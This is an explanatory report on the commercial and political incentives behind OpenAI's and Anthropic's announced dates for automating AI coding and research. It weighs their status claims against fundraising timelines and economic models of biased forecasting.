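# Commercial and political incentives behind AI companies' announced dates for automating coders and researchers

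## What have AI companies announced, and how are they paid for?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have begun to say publicly when those systems will take over the work of building AI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has named a month in 2028. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes figures for how much of its own programming and research Claude already does. Investors, customers, job applicants and governments read these statements, and the companies want something from each of them. This gives a company reasons to announce a date somewhat earlier or later than it really expects. But people inside these companies see unreleased models and internal measurements that outsiders do not, and they may be reporting what they believe, so the incentives alone do not show that any particular date is wrong.

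Much of the confusion about these announcements comes from conflating different kinds of AI system. An automated coder can do the programming work of an AI company's engineers without their help. An automated AI researcher can carry out whole AI research projects by itself. OpenAI also uses the term "automated research intern" for a system much weaker than the automated researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under OpenAI's plan, as Fortune (2026) described it, the full researcher would set its own research questions.

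Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and training more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI define the phrase differently, so a reader who applies one company's definition to the other's announcement will badly misjudge it. Anthropic, in its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*, reserved the phrase for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human in the process, and added "We are not there yet". OpenAI, in its second *Research acceleration* report, subtitled *The jagged frontier* and published in November 2026, defined it as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". By that looser definition, recursive self-improvement is already under way at both companies.

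### The announcement of 28 October 2025

OpenAI first gave its dates in a livestream that Sam Altman, its chief executive, hosted with Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, in late October 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* called them the company's first official timeline for AI research. OpenAI aimed to have its AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the processors that train and run AI models), and what Altman called a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) quotes the word "legitimate" instead of "true".

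According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, Pachocki described the second system as a tool that forms hypotheses, runs experiments and writes up the results with limited human supervision, and he warned listeners not to confuse it with "a human who researches AI". The Decoder reported his technical argument that deep learning would keep improving with scale, particularly with the amount of computing a model uses while it works on a problem. He also thought systems smarter than humans across many critical activities might be less than ten years away. Altman expected "small new discoveries" from OpenAI's systems in 2026 and perhaps big ones in 2028.

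In the recap he posted on X, Altman wrote, "We may totally fail at this goal", and gave the public interest in transparency as his reason for announcing it anyway. He promised to report setbacks as well as progress. In the same presentation, he disclosed about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments. OpenAI also completed a restructuring that week that made it easier to raise money.

### Targets, forecasts and status claims

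Altman's two dates are targets, meaning dates by which a company says it aims to have built something. An honest company can set a target that it expects to miss, because a hard goal may still be worth chasing. A forecast is a statement of when something will probably happen, ideally with a probability attached. For example, The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. A status claim is about the present, such as Anthropic's statement that Claude had authored more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026.

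Goals, forecasts and status claims have to be checked in different ways. If March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, OpenAI will have missed a goal, and Altman can point to his caveat. He gave no probability of meeting the goal, so a listener cannot tell whether OpenAI thought its chances were one in five or four in five. Clark commits himself to more by giving probabilities. One 60% forecast shows little about his accuracy, whether or not the event happens, but with enough forecasts anyone could check whether things he calls 60% likely happen about 60% of the time. Status claims can be checked immediately, but only with access to the company's records, which outsiders mostly lack.

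Reporters easily mistake such goals for predictions. The Information, covering the livestream, wrote of Pachocki's "very specific prediction", but this was a goal that its own sponsor said might totally fail.

OpenAI returned to the March 2028 date twice in the following year, first in a plan published on 8 June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), and again in September. Anthropic mostly described the present. It gave the share of code written by AI, and then a figure for research work, which Raj reported in September in *AI is now building AI*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was more downbeat in July.

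| Date | Speaker | Claim | Type | Stated hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Jack Clark, Anthropic | Roughly 60% chance by the end of 2028 that AI builds its successor with no human involvement | Forecast | The probability itself; about 30% by 2027 |
| 4 June 2026 | Anthropic (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark) | Claude wrote over 80% of merged code; recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" | Status claim, with an undated forecast | Recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable" |
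| 8 June 2026 | Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI | By March 2028 "we may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems" | Forecast | "May"; "our internal belief"; AI works "in tandem" with staff |
| July 2026 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | AI agents were advancing more slowly than he had expected | Status claim | Judged against his own earlier expectation |
| 6 September 2026 | OpenAI | Has reached the "research intern" goal; "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Status claim and target | "According to our measurements"; people still set research priorities |
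| 17 September 2026 | Anthropic, as Raj reported | Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February | Status claim | Not fully autonomous in any area measured |
| 18 November 2026 | OpenAI | Agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March | Status claim | "Humans are still central to AI development" |

OpenAI has kept March 2028 as a target date but changed what it expects by then. In October 2025 it planned to have a true automated AI researcher by that month. In June 2026 it expected AI to be doing a significant fraction of the research alongside people, which could happen without an automated researcher. Altman and Pachocki still listed an automated researcher among OpenAI's three main goals that June, but they no longer explicitly attached the date to it. By September the target was again an automated researcher,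 now described as working "under human supervision".

Journalists interpreted the June sentence in opposite ways. The Decoder, in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, read it as a retreat from full automation by 2028 and left open whether the reasons were technical or social. The Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah reported that OpenAI had predicted recursive self-improvement by March 2028. The Decoder's reading is much closer to the text. Altman and Pachocki wrote that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress "within the next few years", but they gave no date for systems that build their successors unaided.

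### What the status claims count

None of the percentages means that an automated coder exists. When Claude writes 80% of the merged code, an engineer still directs the work and reviews the result. Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity. The 80% is a conservative figure, and Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

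The 26% figure depends more on judgement. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, the AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

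So one version of Claude graded how much work Claude was leading. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged this problem, as well as the lack of a standard method for comparing companies' figures. A lenient grader could rate many AL3 tasks as AL4. If it was equally lenient in February, though, leniency is less likely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, so the trend is probably more reliable than the 26% figure itself.

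OpenAI's percentages are success rates on tasks that researchers chose to hand over, grouped by how long a person would need. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had required at least one human intervention. In November OpenAI counted tasks that agents finished alone, and put the rate for the same length of task at 35%, up from 13% in March. The rate varied widely around that average, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its staff had changed which tasks they delegated. This may explain part of the rise, because people who learn what an agent is good at will give it more of that work, and the success rate goes up even if the agent is no better.

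The most telling evidence in the November report comes from OpenAI asking its researchers who had come up with the core ideas behind recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, those working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the report, some of them described ideas they had developed in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all of theirs. This is far from a system that runs its own projects, but it is progress on the part of the job that both companies describe as the hardest to automate.

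All of this comes from the companies themselves. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, judged in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Raj reported that Anthropic has said it will bring in outside evaluators to monitor key metrics.

### Where the money comes from

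Anthropic's finances are better documented because on 26 October 2026 it published its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Customers are now a large source of money. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, and more than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million over twelve months. The headline net loss of $80.7 billion is misleading because about $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge that arose when the company's valuation rose. The operating loss was $693 million.

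Investors supplied the rest of Anthropic's money. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total raised at $141 billion, with $131 billion still in hand. By his reading of the filing, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", its phrase for AI that builds AI, and the company warns that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get there. If he is right, anyone who buys the shares is betting on automated research, whether or not Anthropic ever names a year for it.

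The largest expense is computing, and much of it is fixed years ahead. The Indian Express cited a New York Times tally of agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, some of them conditional. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported that Amazon is to receive at least $110 billion by April 2036, and that SpaceXAI, itself an AI developer, is to receive up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029.

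OpenAI's finances are similar, though less about them is public. Its infrastructure partners in October 2025 included Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google and SoftBank. Altman named subscriptions, hardware and business customers as the sources of revenue, and said the company would eventually need hundreds of billions of dollars a year. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced draft filings for share sales in early June 2026, within days of their posts on self-improving AI. Anthropic's sale came first, and Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, expected OpenAI's in 2027.

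Anthropic and OpenAI sell the coding agents that their own staff use, Claude Code and Codex. A statement about how much of the company's code or research these agents handle therefore also promotes the product, even when the people who wrote it only meant to be transparent.

An investor who believes in a near date will pay more for a share today, which benefits existing shareholders. At Anthropic, these include strategic partners, who hold non-voting stock that generally converts to ordinary shares on sale, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Clark, whose forecast is the boldest in the table, is one of seven founders who together will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Chip makers and data-centre owners gain when a lender believes the date, because demand for their capacity then looks safer. Sales teams gain when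 a customer decides that waiting is too risky. A government's belief in the date could help or hurt the company, because an official who expects automated research by 2028 may offer the company power plants and contracts, or may decide that it needs a licence.

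## How can an incentive bend a forecast?

An AI company that gains from an early date could lie about it, but most of the ways an incentive can distort a date don't require lying, and some don't require any intent. These mechanisms leave different evidence, so a critic who distrusts an announced date should say which one they suspect. Critics usually accuse companies of naming dates that are too early, but the same mechanisms can also make a date too late.

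### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it is free to make and nobody can enforce it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that cheap talk from an interested party can still convey information, but only coarsely. In their model, a speaker sends a message about a number that only the speaker knows, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour, the speaker in effect reports only which of several intervals the number lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof and repaired it, so the theorem still holds.

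To apply the simplest version of the model to an AI date, suppose investors think an automated AI researcher is equally likely to arrive at any moment between the start of 2027 and the start of 2037, and the company knows when it will arrive. Put the dates on a scale from 0 (the start of 2037) to 1 (the start of 2027), so a higher number means an earlier date. Investors want an accurate estimate, and their loss is the square of their error. The company wants their estimate to exceed the true number by a bias b, and its loss is the square of the estimate's distance from that target. Let b be 0.1, so the company wants investors to think the date is one year earlier than it is.

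If investors believed any date they heard, a company that knew the answer was 2032 would say 2031. Investors would learn to add a year, the company would then say 2030, and so on, so exact dates cannot survive as honest messages. Two vague messages can survive, "near" and "far". Call the cut between them c. Investors who hear "far" guess the middle of the lower interval, which is c/2, and investors who hear "near" guess the middle of the upper one, (1 + c)/2. A company exactly at the cut must not care which message it sends, because otherwise companies just to one side of the cut would switch messages. Its preferred belief is c + b, so that has to lie halfway between the two guesses:

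$$c + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{2} + \frac{1+c}{2}\right), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad c = \frac{1}{2} - 2b.$$

With b at 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, or the start of 2034. The company says "near" whenever the true date is earlier than that, which is 70% of the time. Investors who hear "near" guess the middle of 2030, and those who hear "far" guess the middle of 2035. A third message would be possible only if the bias were under ten months (b below 1/12). The cut reaches zero at a bias of two and a half years (b = 0.25), and at that bias or above, the company's statements convey no information.

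Investors in this model know about the company's bias and allow for it, so their guesses are right on average. But those guesses are less precise, because a company that expects 2028 makes the same announcement as one that expects 2033. The company also does worse than if it could commit to reporting the exact truth, with an expected loss of about 0.041 instead of 0.010. A biased company should therefore be willing to pay for a way to make its claims checkable, which is one selfish reason for an AI company to let in outside evaluators.

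The model assumes that investors know the size and direction of the bias, but in practice they may not. An AI company may want investors to expect automation soon and a regulator to expect it late, and an outsider may not know which audience mattered more when the company chose its words. If cheap talk explains the announcements, companies with different private expectations should all be saying "soon", and experienced listeners should be discounting it. A precise month adds no information in this model, because saying "March 2028" carries no more penalty than saying "soon". In practice, missing a stated month is at least embarrassing, so real announcements aren't pure cheap talk.

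### Who gets to speak

Selection can make a public date too early even when every forecaster is honest. Suppose ten equally well-informed engineers each want to found a company to build an automated AI researcher. Their estimates of the date are right on average and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, so about two thirds of them fall within three years of the true date. If investors fund only the most optimistic engineer, the date the public hears will be about 4.6 years too early on average, because the earliest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies about 1.54 standard deviations before the mean. With a hundred candidates, it would be about 7.5 years too early.

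Those figures are probably too high for AI, because they depend on the engineers' errors being independent. Real researchers read the same papers and talk to each other. If half the variance in their errors is shared, selecting the most optimistic of ten makes the date about 3.3 years early on average. Investors also consider more than optimism. If they choose partly on competence, and competent people make smaller errors, the effect shrinks further.

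A founder selected in this way is sincere, so her private letters would give the same date as her interviews, and the date wouldn't move when a funding round opened. Finding the effect would require asking equally informed people who have no public platform, such as researchers who turned down the job or colleagues in the same laboratory who don't give interviews. Even that comparison would miss part of the effect, because someone who expects automated research in 2060 has less reason to join a company whose plan depends on it.

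### Wanting it to be true

Motivated reasoning means testing a welcome conclusion less strictly than an unwelcome one. It can happen in ordinary technical work. Suppose an engineer runs an agent on twenty research tasks and it succeeds at ten, but two of the successes and two of the failures came from faulty tests. The failures disappoint her, so she looks into each one, finds the two faulty tests and correctly throws those runs out. She has no reason to look into the successes, so the two faulty ones stay in. She reports ten successes in eighteen runs, or 56%, when checking all twenty runs would have given eight in sixteen, or 50%.

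Six percentage points won't move a date by much, but a company's forecast rests on many such judgements, such as which benchmark is representative, whether a plateau is a real limit or a bug, and how much a missing skill will matter. If everyone making these judgements hopes for the same answer, the errors add up instead of cancelling.

Unlike a selection effect, motivated reasoning should change a forecast after the forecaster acquires a stake in it. One sign would be an executive who signs ten years of data-centre contracts and then, without any new evidence, comes to believe in a nearer date. Motivated reasoning is much harder to detect from the outside than lying, because an executive who had convinced himself would use the same date in his internal plan as in his speeches, so internal documents that would expose a liar wouldn't expose him. The usual protections are to fix the success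 criteria before the runs and to give the grading to someone who doesn't know which result the company would like.

### True statements, carefully chosen

A forecaster spreads probabilities over many years, but a public statement usually reports only one point from that spread. Suppose a forecaster thinks the system is as likely to arrive before 2032 as after, and gives a 20% chance to its arriving by the end of 2028. She can truthfully tell investors that it "could arrive by 2028" and tell a nervous regulator that it probably won't arrive by 2028, or even by 2030. Anyone who hears only one of these statements will badly misjudge what she believes.

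In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki described what "may" be true by March 2028, a wording that fits a wide range of private probabilities. Clark's two published probabilities fit a much narrower range of beliefs, since together they put his median somewhere in 2028.

A company that tracks dozens of measures of its own automation can similarly choose to publish the one that looks best this quarter. Economists have studied such selective reporting separately from cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this research to work by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981, in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. This restriction can help the listener. Suppose every AI company knows what share of its research its AI leads, and could prove it. The company with the highest share publishes. Listeners then assume that the silent companies have lower shares, so the company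 with the next-highest share publishes to distinguish itself from the rest. This continues until only the company with the lowest share has nothing to gain by publishing.

That argument fails for AI research partly because outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has a poor figure or never measured one. Companies also define "leads" and "completes" differently, so a rival's number isn't a clear challenge. And some companies may prefer to hide a high figure, from a regulator for instance. Silence is therefore hard to interpret. A more useful sign is when a company publishes a measure while it is rising, then drops or redefines it. OpenAI's November report is a mild counterexample, since it gave a poor success rate for one kind of task alongside a good one for another.

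### Targets that help to bring themselves about

Announcing a target date can also change when the system arrives. Sociologists study this effect in a field they call the sociology of expectations (Borup, Brown and colleagues' 2006 editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*). The central claim of *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) is that promises turn into requirements. An AI company might announce an automated researcher for 2028. Its managers then assign staff and processors to the goal, its suppliers plan capacity around it, and its rivals start similar projects for fear of being late. By then, many people have to deliver the system. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argued that such promises matter most before a product has shown its practical value, when somebody still has to keep the investment coming. Joly and Le Renard (2021)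 added that promises coordinate the many different parties whose work the technology needs.

This has limits. *How and why theories matter* (Sutton and colleagues, 2009) lists conditions under which a theory can become self-fulfilling. People have to know about it and be able to act on it, practical arrangements have to change to fit it, and its supporters need the power to make those changes. OpenAI's leaders largely meet these conditions inside OpenAI, where they decide which projects get the processors. They have no comparable power over whether the methods work. A target can speed up work that mostly needs money and effort, but it can't ensure that researchers find a missing idea on time.

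The standard example is Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip will double every year or two. According to Mollick (2006), chip makers used the prediction to set production goals, and meeting those goals then confirmed the prediction. He thought the law's glowing reputation didn't match its actual record. MIT Technology Review's *Great expectations* judged that innovators are generally bad at managing expectations and called Moore's law a magnificent exception. Progress on Moore's law is also easier to check than progress toward an automated researcher, because anybody can count transistors.

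If a target is working in this way, money and staff should move towards it after the announcement, and the system should arrive earlier than independent forecasters had expected. A date that was too optimistic when announced could then still turn out right. The test fails if the company that set the target also defines success. By its own measurements, OpenAI reached its "research intern" goal in the month it had named, so extra effort and a convenient definition are both possible explanations.

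### Evidence from other industries

Few of the AI companies' announced dates have passed, so the best measurements of these mechanisms come from businesses with longer records. In *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, Rogers and Stocken (2002) compared 955 annual profit forecasts, which 600 listed companies issued between 1996 and 2000, with the profits those companies later reported. They also scored how hard each company's profit was to predict, using five signs such as disagreement among stock analysts. They reasoned that a manager can bias a forecast more safely when even an honest one would often be wrong.

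Where profits were hard to predict, companies in financial distress made more optimistic forecasts than healthy ones, with a t-statistic of 8.98 (researchers usually take anything above about 2 as unlikely to be chance). Companies in industries dominated by a few large firms instead understated their prospects, with a t-statistic of −3.30. Rogers and Stocken had predicted this because a gloomy forecast may discourage new competitors. Their whole model explained about 27% of the variation in forecast errors, so most of it came from other factors. The published version (Rogers and Stocken 2005, *The Accounting Review*) also examined the threat of lawsuits and managers' trading in their own companies' shares.

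The authors interpret these patterns as strategy. Motivated reasoning explains the optimism of distressed firms equally well, since a manager who fears for his job has a motive to believe in a recovery and can do so when the evidence is ambiguous. The understatement is harder to explain as motivated reasoning, because few managers want to believe that profits will be poor. It looks much more like a deliberate choice about what to tell competitors.

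Investors discounted some of this optimism. When a company forecast more profit than analysts expected, its share price rose less if the forecast was predictably optimistic. But investors took disappointing forecasts at face value, although these were on average about as optimistic as the ones that beat expectations. Prices corrected only over the next thirty trading days. Readers of AI forecasts could make the same mistake. A company that moves its date from 2028 to 2030 sounds candid, so readers may stop discounting its forecast even if 2030 is also too early.

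AI companies have more room for error, honest or otherwise, than these managers had. The managers in the sample made their forecasts an average of 191 days before the end of the financial year, and an audited figure followed. AI companies name dates for an automated researcher years in advance, and there is no agreed definition to audit the result against. The managers' specific incentives apply less closely to AI companies. Anthropic still has most of the money it has raised, so it isn't in the position of a firm near bankruptcy. AI also has few leading companies, which makes it more like the concentrated industries, where managers issued understated forecasts.

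Companies about to sell shares have a more obvious motive. *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings* (Lang and Lundholm, 2000) found that listed companies published much more about themselves starting six months before they sold more stock, especially in the categories where they had most discretion. The increase tended to be largest when existing shareholders were also selling. When the sale was announced, share prices fell much more at companies that had sharply increased their disclosure than at those that had published at a steady rate, and only the first group's prices kept falling afterwards. Lang and Lundholm suspected hype, but the number of forward-looking statements didn't change, probably because securities law discouraged them before a sale.

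*Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry* (Shroff, Sun and colleagues, 2013) used a better natural experiment than an earlier study of 41 small industrial companies in 1992. In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission relaxed the rules on what a company may say before a share sale. Shroff and colleagues compared companies' disclosures before and after the change, using the same companies' disclosures at other times and similar companies that weren't selling shares as controls. Once the rules allowed it, companies issued about 36% more forecasts and 17% more press releases ahead of their sales, and a disproportionate share of these contained good news. If that had been hype, the companies with the most good news should have done worst afterwards. Shroff and colleagues found no such relation, but warned that this test was weak because the sample was small. The gap between buyers'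 and sellers' prices also narrowed by about 17%, which suggests that investors felt better informed.

A burst of optimistic statements before a fundraising round is weak evidence of exaggeration by itself, because companies with real good news also want investors to hear it. The share studies used later share prices to tell exaggeration from real good news. A private AI company has no daily share price, so outsiders have to wait to see whether the promised systems arrive on time.

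Companies may keep exaggerating even when investors see through it. Shivakumar (2000), in *Do firms mislead investors by overstating earnings before seasoned equity offerings?*, found that companies inflated their reported profits before share sales and that investors inferred this and corrected for it. Rogers and Stocken describe a theoretical result by Fischer and Verrecchia in which managers still have a reason to exaggerate even though the market corrects perfectly. Suppose investors add two years to every date an AI company announces. If a company expects 2032 and says so, investors will assume 2034. To convey 2032, it has to say 2030, which justifies the investors' adjustment.

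Software companies supply the closest parallel. They often announced unfinished products, which the trade called vaporware. Of 123 important software products announced in advance between 1985 and 1995, 47% came out more than three months late (Bayus, Jain and Rao, 2001). Some of these delays may have been tactical. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* models a company that untruthfully announces a product to deter a rival from developing the same thing. But we can't infer a motive from lateness, because software projects run late even when nobody outside the company is waiting for them.

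Investors seem to care more about the evidence behind an announcement than about the announcement itself. Prasad Mishra and Bhabra (2001), in *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre-announcement signals*, measured how share prices moved when companies announced future products. Prices rose when announcements came with evidence and were hard to reverse, but investors ignored announcements that a company could easily take back. Economists call an action a costly signal if someone who didn't believe what it implies would lose too much by taking it. A company that names a month for an automated researcher risks little by comparison.

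### What holds a biased speaker back

A company that will need to be believed again has something to lose by exaggerating. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2010) modelled product announcements as pure cheap talk and found that reputation alone could make them partly informative. Rogers and Stocken cite Stocken's earlier theoretical work, which found that a manager who can't prove what he knows will still report it truthfully almost all the time if he is patient, investors judge him over a long enough run of forecasts, and the later accounts are a good enough check. Stocken told Knowledge at Wharton that his and Rogers's data fitted this, since managers manipulated less when they were more likely to be exposed, but he doubted that market forces were enough on their own.

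An announced date for automated research meets those conditions poorly. It is a single forecast, and by the time it falls due, the company has already raised the money and the executive may have left. A goal such as "a significant fraction of our research" can also mean several things. Legal liability adds some restraint, mainly for companies that sell shares to the public. In other industries, missing a deadline can be expensive. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) found that 101 companies that missed their product launch dates lost 5.25% of their market value on average when they announced the delay. But those companies had promised products, and customers could see when they were missing.

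Companies have stronger reasons to be accurate in claims about their current progress than in forecasts. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures every few months to investors and recruits they will need again, and anyone can compare one quarter's figure with the last if the definition stays the same. A company that expects to raise money repeatedly also has more reason to protect its reputation than one that plans to raise it once.

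### What a motive proves

A company's interest in a near date weakens its announcement as evidence, and the more likely the company would be to announce that date without believing it, the weaker the evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's internal results point to 2028, and that a company with such results would announce 2028 nine times in ten. A company with no stake in the date would announce 2028 only one time in ten, through honest error, if its results pointed elsewhere. Hearing its announcement should then raise the listener's estimate from 30% to about 79%. A company that benefits from a near date might announce 2028 six times in ten even if its results pointed elsewhere, so its announcement should raise the estimate to only about 39%.

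Even the self-interested announcement leaves the probability slightly higher than before. If the company would have said 2028 regardless of its results, the listener should stay at 30% and rely on other evidence. The announcement should lower the probability only if the company were more likely to make it when its results were bad. The distressed firms in Rogers and Stocken's sample suggest that this can happen, but a critic would have to show that an AI company is in that position.

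The belief in a near date may also have come first and led to the financial interest. Someone who became convinced years ago that AI would soon do AI research had a good reason to found an AI company, or to join one and keep the shares. That person now has a large financial interest in a near date, but would have named much the same date before having that interest.

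## Do companies announce nearer dates when they are raising money?

Investors pay for a company's future profits, and they pay less for profits that are further away. Suppose they want a return of 25% a year, which is high but plausible for a risky young company. A dollar of profit in three years is worth 1/1.25³, or about 51 cents, today, and a dollar in eight years is worth about 17 cents. The same profits are therefore worth about three times as much if they start in three years instead of eight. If an AI company's profits depended entirely on an automated AI researcher, persuading investors that it will arrive in 2029 instead of 2034 would roughly triple the company's price.

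Delay reduces the value much less at lower discount rates. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, used a rate of 9.74% to value Anthropic, at which a five-year delay divides the value by about 1.6. NDTV Profit's *'You Are Not Entitled To...'* reports that several of his readers thought this rate too low for a company with such uncertain prospects. Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Says AI Has Reached Its ‘Bar Mitzvah Moment’* reports his calculation that, to justify a price of $2 trillion at a 10% rate, Anthropic would need about $1.2 trillion of annual revenue within ten years, or nearly $2 trillion if it took fifteen.

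Even investors who mostly disregard an announcement may pay more because of it. The listener in the earlier example raised their belief in a near date only from 30% to 39%. If "near" means profits in three years and the alternative is eight, that change raises the value of those profits by about 11% at a 25% discount rate, and by about 5% at Damodaran's rate. If those profits accounted for all of a company's trillion-dollar value, the increase would be about $50 billion to $110 billion.

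### Wages and software budgets

The kind of system a company promises matters at least as much as the date. Suppose a bank pays an engineer $200,000 a year and spends $5,000 a year on software for her. A vendor with a better programming tool competes for part of the $5,000. A vendor with an automated coder that did her whole job could charge $50,000 a year and still save the bank three quarters of her salary.

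Brian Judge, in *Las advertencias interesadas de las empresas de IA* (the Spanish version of his 2026 essay for Project Syndicate), argues that AI companies need this comparison to justify their valuations. Judge directs research at a finance and democracy programme at the University of California, Berkeley. He writes that software that drafts emails and summarises documents competes for the IT budget, while a system that replaces the worker competes for the payroll. Coding agents have already started to move from the first budget to the second. *The AI Industry Is Running Out of Time*, a June 2026 newsletter essay by Alberto, reports that Uber capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month per AI coding tool. Uber imposed the cap to reduce its spending, but it still allows $18,000 a year per tool, far more than a company normally pays for one person's software.

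Anthropic explicitly made the comparison with wages when it filed to sell shares. Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* reports that the company based its market estimate on the economic value of everything knowledge workers do, which it put at more than $40 trillion in 2025. Most companies base theirs on the number of possible customers and what each might spend. In August, Anthropic had been pitching investors a market of about $30 trillion. *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026) reports that analysts considered that figure as much marketing as calculation. Even on generous assumptions, Damodaran put the present market for AI products and services at about $250 billion.

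The size of that market isn't a sales forecast. In the filing, Anthropic wrote about making knowledge workers "meaningfully more productive", not about replacing them. Competition would also limit prices. If three companies sold equally good automated coders, the price would fall towards the cost of running them, and customers would keep most of the saved wages.

Damodaran's estimates of Anthropic's value, reported in Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation*, run from minus $373 billion to $4.04 trillion, depending on his assumptions about revenue, profit margins and the cost of computing. Revenue in 2036 is $200 billion in the worst case and $1.5 trillion in the best. His central estimate of $1.475 trillion assumes that the most powerful models will displace highly paid white-collar staff. A company therefore has more to gain from convincing investors that AI will do whole jobs than from moving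 the date by a year or two. An announcement such as OpenAI's March 2028 target combines that claim with a near date.

### The financing calendar

If the companies time or slant their announcements to suit investors, the announcements should cluster around fundraising, and at first sight they do. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed the restructuring that made it easier to raise money and first announced its target dates of September 2026 and March 2028.

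Both companies then raised money repeatedly. Anthropic hired a law firm in December 2025 to prepare an initial public offering, or IPO (a company's first sale of shares to the public), and was seeking a valuation of $300 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. By February investors valued it at $380 billion. That month OpenAI announced $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). It closed a $122 billion round on 31 March, according to The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion*. The two OpenAI announcements look like stages of one round, since its starting valuation of $730 billion in February plus $122 billion equals the $852 billion valuation it announced in March. In May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a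 valuation of $965 billion, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO*.

Announcements and fundraising came closest together in June. Anthropic confidentially filed a draft S-1 on 1 June, according to *Anthropic IPO* (2026) on the Czech trading site forexsrovnavac.cz. Alberto's essay of 4 June also places the filing in that week. *When AI builds itself* came out three days after the filing. On 8 June OpenAI announced its own draft filing and published the plan in which Altman and Pachocki returned to March 2028. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies also released their most powerful models yet in the same fortnight.

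| Date | Financing event | The same company's announcements about automated research |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI completes its restructuring | First dates for the research intern and automated researcher, same day |
| December 2025 | Anthropic hires lawyers for a share sale | None nearby |
| February 2026 | Anthropic raises money at $380 billion | None nearby |
| February 2026 | OpenAI announces $110 billion of new money | None nearby |
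| 31 March 2026 | OpenAI closes the round at $122 billion | None nearby |
| May 2026 | Anthropic raises $65 billion at $965 billion | Jack Clark's personal forecast, same month |
| 1 June 2026 | Anthropic files a draft S-1 | *When AI builds itself*, three days later |
| 8 June 2026 | OpenAI announces its draft S-1 | *Built for broad benefit*, same day |
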